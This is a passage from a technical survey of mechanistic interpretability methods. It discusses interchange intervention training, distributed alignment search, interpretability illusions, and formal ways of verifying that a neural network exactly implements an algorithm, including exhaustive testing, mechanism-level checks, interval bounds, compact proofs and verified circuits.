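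Avoiding unnatural states altogether would be a mistake. If two activations always change together on real inputs, we have to separate them to find out which one matters, and that creates a state that no input produces. Interchange intervention training (IIT) also trains the later layers on swapped states, so these states aren't new to the network. But this training can create mechanisms that are active only in swapped states.

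**Keeping swapped states close to natural ones.** Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence with the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in *Model Alignment Search*. Suppose a swap should leave one variable with the value $u$ and another with the value $w$. We average the natural activations that have those two values to get a target, $h_{CL}$, and penalise the swapped activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

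$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

They added this penalty to a version of DAS that learns the size of the site, and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on the penalty, the divergence fell and the IIA stayed about the same.

They also tested a modified penalty, which covers only the directions aligned with a variable, on a small network with ten classes. Training the alignment on this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an IIA above 99%. The penalty also gave better results when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 alignments, IIA on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance. Those runs used three different training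 losses, so the choice of loss may explain some of the relationship.

In these experiments the network's weights were frozen, but we could add the same penalty to IIT. In the updated conjunction network, swapping in $h_1$ from (True, False) and $h_2$ from (False, True) gives the state (0.5012, 0.5512). The natural state for (True, True) is (0.5512, 0.6012). Each value is off by 0.05, the size of the stray weights. If we set both stray weights to zero, every swapped state becomes a natural one and all the answers remain correct, so the penalty would push training in a useful direction. But a network can also reduce the squared distance by shrinking all its activations, so the penalty would need some care. Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

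### Dormant pathways

Swapping part of a state can change the answer even when swapping the whole state doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose part of a network has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would change the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

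Swapping both coordinates from A into B changes $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. The second coordinate is still 0, so the answer stays the same. Now suppose we swap only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has moved to 1, so the answer changes. The diagonal combines a difference between the prompts that doesn't affect the output with a direction that is inactive for both prompts, even though it appears to carry the difference between them.

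Makelov and colleagues report this in the task where a language model completes a sentence about Mary and John. Using DAS, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier study of the circuit had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing. They found similar directions for factual knowledge, and argue that editing the weights of a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer about it. They don't reject DAS, though. In the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, they found a direction for name position that further experiments supported.

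Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), they argue that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that the illusions depend on which definition of causality we use. Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

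Whether a direction is "dormant" depends on the choice of coordinates. We can describe the same two-dimensional activations using the diagonal $v$ and the direction at right angles to it, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations along both directions differ between the prompts and affect the answer, but their effects cancel. Neither direction is dormant in this description, and $v$ is a cause of the answer under the usual test of changing it while holding the rest fixed. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but consider it implausible that so many parts of a network contain pairs of directions whose effects cancel perfectly.

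Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure this cancellation by comparing the effect of swapping part of a state with the effect of swapping the whole. They prove that, for changes small enough that second-order terms can be ignored, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along the diagonal moves the second coordinate by +1, swapping along the other direction moves it by −1, and swapping the whole state leaves it unchanged.

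Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to search the last state before the output in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task. Swapping only the direction they found moved the answer 3.0 times as far as swapping the whole state. Across six small models, the factor was between 2.0 and 4.8. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they replaced it with a squared error whose target was the effect of swapping the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, which suggests that much of it comes from the training objective.

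IIT often uses cross-entropy too, so it may also favour oversized effects. IIA can be high despite them, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. But Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison works only when a swap should produce the source's own answer. In hierarchical equality, swapping *Left* alone should produce the answer for the source's left pair combined with the base's right pair, while swapping the whole layer should produce the source's answer. The two effects can therefore rightly differ.

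**Cancellation at a fixed site.** In IIT the site is usually a fixed group of activations, so nobody searches for a convenient diagonal. Fixed sites can still cancel, as in an example from an appendix by Grant and colleagues. A network has four activations and answers according to the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

One input gives the activations $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so $y = 1$. Another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, so $y = -1$. Copying $h_2$ from the second input into the first changes $y$ to $-1$, and copying it the other way changes $y$ to $1$. The site $h_2$ has an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that stores the answer in one variable and then outputs it, even though $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel on both inputs and the answer seems to come from $h_3$ and $h_4$.

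The pair $h_3$ and $h_4$ also has an IIA of 100%. Going from the first input to the second, $h_1$ raises $y$ by 2, while $h_2$ and the pair each lower it by 2. On these two inputs, we could equally say that $h_1$ cancels the pair and $h_2$ carries the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact balance is unlikely in practical models, because it requires weights that are multiples of each other or inputs with little variety. However, the interchange loss doesn't penalise it.

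### Alignments that do the computing

DAS normally looks for a site using a linear map, such as a rotation of the activations. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if we allow any reversible map. They prove that almost any algorithm for a task is then an exact abstraction of almost any network that does the task, using only values that the network can produce from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

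- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the correct answer on every input.

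The proof uses states that no input produces. After a swap, the map translates the new combination of values back into activations. If that combination never occurs naturally, the map can be defined to produce activations from which the rest of the network computes the answer the algorithm requires. The spare units preserve information about the input that later layers need. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

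In practice, some maps learned with small reversible neural networks were surprisingly successful. For hierarchical equality, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, while non-linear maps were almost perfect at every layer. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%. For the task with two names, non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

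The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't do the task. When base and source are the same input, a swap through any reversible map leaves the activations unchanged, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. The full interchange loss includes all such pairs, so it can't be zero for a network that can't do the task. The 100% must come from a test set with few or no such pairs.

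The learned maps also failed when the training and test sets used different names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to judging an alignment. The theorem also no longer applies if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

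In IIT, the researcher fixes the alignment before training, so a flexible map can't explain a good score. But the weights are flexible, and a simple construction shows that this can be enough for a perfect score. If a network does the task and a non-linear map gives it a perfect IIA, we can insert layers that compute the map, followed by layers that undo it. The ordinary outputs don't change, but the map's coordinates are now activations of the enlarged network, so an alignment fixed to those activations has the same perfect IIA.

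Neither the interchange loss nor the task loss rules out such weights, if the network has enough layers around the site to represent them. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find them.

When the map is separate from the network, we can object that the algorithm may describe the map better than it describes the network. That objection no longer applies to the enlarged network, because the extra layers are part of it and so the formal relation is true of it. But on ordinary inputs, one set of extra layers only undoes the other, and the original layers still compute the output.

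A low IIT loss also isn't evidence that the network would have learned the algorithm without IIT, or that other networks use it. IIT trained the network to use this algorithm, and a large enough network could probably learn a different algorithm for the same task just as well.

### Several algorithms in one network

According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. This is often harmless. For example, an algorithm for hierarchical equality with only *Left* as an intermediate variable is a less detailed version of the one with both *Left* and *Right*, and both can be true of the same network.

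A network trained only on inputs and outputs could solve the logic task in *Bucketing the Good Apples* with either of two equivalent formulas, $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ and $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. Training with IIT doesn't guarantee that the network uses the formula we chose, as the following made-up network shows.

The network computes $A = o_1 \wedge o_2$, $P = o_1 \vee o_3$ and $Q = o_2 \vee o_3$. It then recomputes $o_1 \wedge o_2$ from the input and compares the result with $A$. It outputs $P \wedge Q$ if they match and $A \vee o_3$ if they differ.

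Without a swap, $A$ always matches the input, so the network always uses the second formula, $P \wedge Q$. Suppose our intended algorithm is the first formula, $A \vee o_3$, with $A$ as its intermediate variable. When a swap changes $A$, it no longer matches the input, so the network outputs $A \vee o_3$, which is correct. When a swap leaves $A$ unchanged, the network outputs $P \wedge Q$, which gives the same answer. All 64 swaps at $A$ therefore pass. Swaps at $P$ and $Q$, separately or together, also pass for the second formula, because $A$ still matches the input and the network still outputs $P \wedge Q$. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%.

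The network's output equals $A \vee o_3$ in every state that a swap at $A$ can create, so the first formula correctly describes what changing $A$ does. But it is misleading about how the network produces its ordinary answers, because those can depend on $P$, a variable the formula doesn't have. On an input where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are True and $o_3$ is False, the network outputs True. If we replace $P$ with its value from an input where everything is False, the output changes to False.

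The strictness loss of Gupta and colleagues would penalise this, because $P$ is outside the first formula's alignment and swapping it changes the answer.

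## Can exact abstraction be checked without sampling?

We can check exact abstraction without sampling if the network or its set of inputs is small enough. We can test every intervention, check each of the algorithm's mechanisms separately, or calculate bounds that cover infinitely many activations at once. Researchers have also used the internal structure of small trained networks to write formal proofs about them, but the best-known of these proofs are not about abstraction.

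### Testing every intervention

Exhaustive testing is the simplest approach. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the handcrafted hierarchical equality network on every aligned intervention. The result is certain, but it applies only to the inputs tested and the site values they produce.

The time needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. At a million runs per second, testing all 250 billion pairs from the language inference training set would take about three days. Testing every swap with two sources would take about 4,000 years.

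Sometimes we can replace the tests with algebra. In the handcrafted network, let $L$ be the distance between the two vectors in the left pair (the sum of the absolute differences) and $R$ the same for the right pair. According to the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues, the network's answer depends on the sign of

$$|L - R| - (1-\varepsilon)(L + R)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. If exactly one pair matches, the score is $\varepsilon$ times the other pair's distance, which is positive. If both match, it is zero. If neither matches, it is negative as long as the smaller distance is more than $\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)$ times the larger. For the three shapes in the paper, the smallest distance between different shapes is about 81% of the largest, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.89 works.

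This also covers every swap, because $L$ is the sum of the four activations at the *Left* site and $R$ is the same sum for *Right*. It doesn't cover arbitrary site values, though. If we write a tiny positive number into one site and a large one into the other, both sites read as mismatches, but the score is positive and the answer is wrong.

### Checking one mechanism at a time

The mechanism-level abstraction of Lorenz and Tull matches the network to the algorithm piece by piece. For each variable $X$ in the algorithm, we take the part of the network that leads from the sites of $X$'s parents to the site of $X$. We can run that part and read the result, or read the parents' sites and apply the algorithm's mechanism. The two must agree:

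$$\tau_X\big(n_X(z)\big) = f_X\big(\tau(z)\big) \quad \text{for all } z$$

Here $z$ is any setting of the parents' sites, $n_X$ is the part of the network, $f_X$ is the algorithm's mechanism for $X$, and $\tau$ stands for the readings.

There is also a condition on the wiring. Information from another variable's site may reach $X$'s site only through the sites of $X$'s parents. Lorenz and Tull call an alignment "simple" if it has no other routes. They prove that for deterministic models, such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its alignment is simple. (Models with random mechanisms may need a stricter condition, because two variables that share a random unit can't each have a separate copy of it.)

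This is stronger than constructive abstraction, which only requires $X$ to have the right reading once we fix its parents, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose we change the output stage of the updated conjunction network so that it rounds each hidden unit to True if it is above 0.3 and to False otherwise, then takes their conjunction. The output is now correct for any real numbers we write into $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction even with complete readings. But $x_2$ still affects $h_1$ through a weight of 0.05. This weight never changes a reading, but it rules out mechanism-level abstraction because $x_2$ is not a parent of $V_1$.

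The equation above makes joint tests unnecessary. Suppose we intervene on any set of sites, then go through the other variables in order from input to output. When we reach a variable, its parents already have the right readings, because we either set them or checked them earlier. The equation then guarantees that the variable has the right reading too. By the time we reach the output, we have covered the whole intervention, however many sources it uses.

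The number of checks therefore adds across mechanisms instead of multiplying. For hierarchical equality, we check *Left* on nine pairs of shapes, *Right* on nine pairs, and the output on the 49 combinations of site values. These 67 checks replace all 544,644 interventions. They cover only site values that inputs produce, but because of the wiring, interchange interventions can't create any others.

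Lorenz and Tull note that we can define this potentially broad class of abstractions without mentioning interventions. The wiring condition also identifies several networks that pass interchange tests for the wrong reasons. In the network with two direct copies of $x$, the input reaches $b$ without passing through $a$. In the three-site parity network, every input bit reaches every site. In the logic network that switches between two formulas, $o_1$ reaches the output through $P$ as well as through $A$.

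Most trained networks will fail the condition too. In a fully connected layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and ordinary training almost never makes a weight exactly zero. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every layer. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice have simple alignments. In ordinary trained networks, some probably do not, at least when the sites are smaller than a whole layer.

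### Bounding a whole region of activations

Abstract interpretation, a program analysis method from the 1970s, runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The simplest description is an interval. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $2x + 1$ is between 1 and 3, and one calculation covers every $x$ in the range.

We can use intervals to prove an abstraction over infinitely many inputs. Suppose the updated conjunction network (with its original output stage) receives noisy inputs, where False is any number from 0 to 0.1 and True is any number from 0.9 to 1. We first calculate the range of each hidden unit for each value of its variable, and then the range of the score:

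| $V_1$ | $V_2$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Range of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.451 to 0.551 | 0.496 to 0.601 | 0.021 to 0.232 |
| True | False | 0.451 to 0.551 | 0 to 0.105 | −0.487 to −0.277 |
| False | True | 0 to 0.100 | 0.496 to 0.601 | −0.440 to −0.230 |
| False | False | 0 to 0.100 | 0 to 0.105 | −0.949 to −0.739 |

The score is positive only in the first row, so the network gives the right answer after every interchange intervention, single or joint. If we raise the noise from 0.1 to above about 0.12, the proof no longer works, and the network gives the wrong answer after some interventions.

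Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which the models have no feedback loops and each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level variable. The high-level values are descriptions such as intervals. Running the low-level model and then abstracting the result has to give the same answer as abstracting first and then running the high-level model.

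Abstract interpretation usually doesn't require agreement, only that the calculated set contain every true value. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, because it ignores that both terms are the same number. This bound is valid, but the exact result is 0. So a valid bound on a network's output is not, by itself, evidence that the network implements any particular algorithm. The table above proves abstraction because each row corresponds to one setting of the algorithm's variables and has one correct answer.

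Loose bounds get looser with each layer, which limits the method in deep networks. Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because a joint swap can set the sites to values from unrelated inputs, so treating the sites as independent doesn't loosen the bounds. The bounds can still be loose within each site and in the layers that follow.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of a network's internals to shorten proofs about its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has 8,320 weights and one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs is 99.92%.

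The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. When a number increases by one, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues use the program's running time as a measure of the proof's length. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

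| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Check fewer cases, using more of the interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

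The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third strategy takes only 16 times less computation than the second but loses 25 points. The last one proves that the network is right on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

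The bounds get worse because the proofs use the worst case for whatever they leave unexplained. For example, minimising two terms separately may give a variable one value in the first term and a different value in the second. Approximation errors cause a similar problem. Gross and colleagues could replace the matrix that determines attention with a very simple one with little loss of accuracy. But when they simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the total error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

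Gross and colleagues prove bounds on a transformer's accuracy, which is a property of its ordinary behaviour, though they describe their work as a formal proof that the transformer implements an algorithm. The tightest bound comes from running the network on every input, which uses no interpretation, so a tight bound is evidence for an interpretation only if the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to measure the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

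The theorem template allows any score with a formal definition. Replacing accuracy with agreement after a swap would give a proven lower bound on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), though Gross and colleagues consider only accuracy. A short proof would be even more useful for IIA, because testing every pair of inputs would take about 17 million times as many runs as testing every input. Proving exact abstraction would need a bound of 100%, and most of their short proofs give bounds far below that.

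### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit behaves like the full network over a continuous region of inputs. They use a neural network verifier, which tries to prove that an output property holds for every input in a region. Their circuits can have either of two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** If we set everything outside the circuit to fixed values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's on every input in the region.
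- **Patching robustness.** For a few given inputs, the output stays within $\delta$ of the original when everything outside the circuit has the values it takes on any single input in the region.

To check these properties, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and give that to the verifier. They start with the full network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. For comparison, they run the search using only the given inputs, without a verifier.

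The results for input robustness, with a region around each of three images, were:

| Network's task | Components | Largest change per pixel | Robust circuits without a verifier | Average search time with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
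| Runway images for steering aircraft | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The search took less than a second on average without a verifier. The circuits found with a verifier were all robust and only slightly larger than those found without one. On the network for photographs, finding circuits with patching robustness took an average of 90 minutes.

The regions have to be small for the circuits to be useful. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 for handwritten digits, the average proven circuit contained about 29 of the 31 neurons. The guarantee then covers more images, but the circuit hardly simplifies the network.

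The tolerance also matters, because a circuit can meet the guarantee and still give a different answer from the full network. For the three classification tasks, the main experiments limit only the change in the correct class's score, to 2 or 5 points depending on the task, so another class could still score higher.

Neither guarantee proves that the network follows a chosen algorithm, because both compare the circuit with the full network without assigning a meaning to any activation. Patching robustness is closer to the strictness loss of Gupta and colleagues, which penalises unaligned nodes for affecting the output. Patching robustness tests all the components outside the circuit together by replacing their values with those from one real input, but it covers only a few base inputs.

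The same tools could test abstraction with a small change. We could run one copy of the network on the source and another on the base, feed the site's value from the first copy into the same site in the second, and use the verifier to try to prove that the output matches the algorithm's. Each query would cover every base in one region and every source in another, provided the algorithm gives the same answer for all those pairs. For 100 regions and one site, this would take 10,000 queries. Hadad and colleagues limit the main search in each query to 45 seconds. With that limit, the searches would take at most about five days in total. Some queries would probably time out, as 1% to 5% did in their main tests of input robustness.

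### Fixing the structure in advance

If we design the network ourselves, we can build the wiring condition into it. Lorenz and Tull mention the case where each mechanism in the algorithm has its own neural network. For hierarchical equality, one small network would receive only the left pair, another only the right pair, and a third would combine their outputs.

As in the handcrafted network, every interchange intervention then gives the same output as some ordinary run, so testing all 81 inputs is enough. Even when we can't test every input, the failure rate after a random interchange intervention equals the ordinary error rate if the left and right pairs are independent in the data.

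The wiring limits what information reaches a site, but it doesn't determine what the site computes. The left network could copy both objects to its output and leave the comparison to the third network. The interchange tests would still pass, because we could read *Left* from the copied objects.

We can prevent this by making each site a single bit. For any given right pair, the correct answer depends on whether the left pair matches. If the network is right on all 81 inputs, the left bit must differ between matching and mismatching pairs. A bit has only two values, so the left bit must store either *Left* or its opposite. The right bit must likewise store *Right* or its opposite. The sites then have only four joint values, all of which occur on ordinary inputs. In this design, passing all 81 ordinary tests proves constructive abstraction with complete readings, without interventions.

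However, we have to know the algorithm before building the network, and the separate parts can't share any computation. A hard limit of one bit also makes training harder, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the bit, so gradient descent gets no signal. The method also can't be applied to an existing language model without changing its architecture.

Tasks with natural inputs pose a further problem. In the vision task with four digits, we could restrict each site to ten values and check the output stage on all 10,000 combinations. But we would still have to show that each site recognises its digit correctly, and that would require a sample of images, because nobody has formally defined which images count as a 7.

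### How far the methods reach

| Method | Does it prove abstraction? | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every intervention | Yes, for the inputs tested | The number of runs grows as $n(n+1)^k$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ variables |
| Checking each mechanism | Yes | Information can't bypass the aligned sites |
| Bounding regions of site values | Yes, if the regions cover every value in the claim | Bounds become loose in deep networks |
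| Compact proofs | No, they prove a minimum accuracy | Short proofs give weak bounds |
| Circuits with guarantees | No, they prove that the circuit's output is close to the full network's | Minutes to hours per circuit, for small regions |
| Fixed structure | Only together with tests of what each part computes | We have to choose the algorithm before training |

The networks in these studies are very small by current standards. The largest one Hadad and colleagues tested, a traffic-sign network, has about 273,000 weights, calculated from its layer sizes. BERT, the language model in the 2022 experiments, has about 400 times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect verifiers to keep improving. In 2024, Gross and colleagues left larger networks with MLPs and more complex tasks to future work.

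For a large language model, the most practical exact check is still to test every intervention on a fixed list of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and two variables, there are two million single swaps, which are feasible for many models, and a billion double swaps, which require much more compute. Passing all of them would prove interchange agreement on those 1,000 prompts, but claims about other prompts would still depend on sampling.
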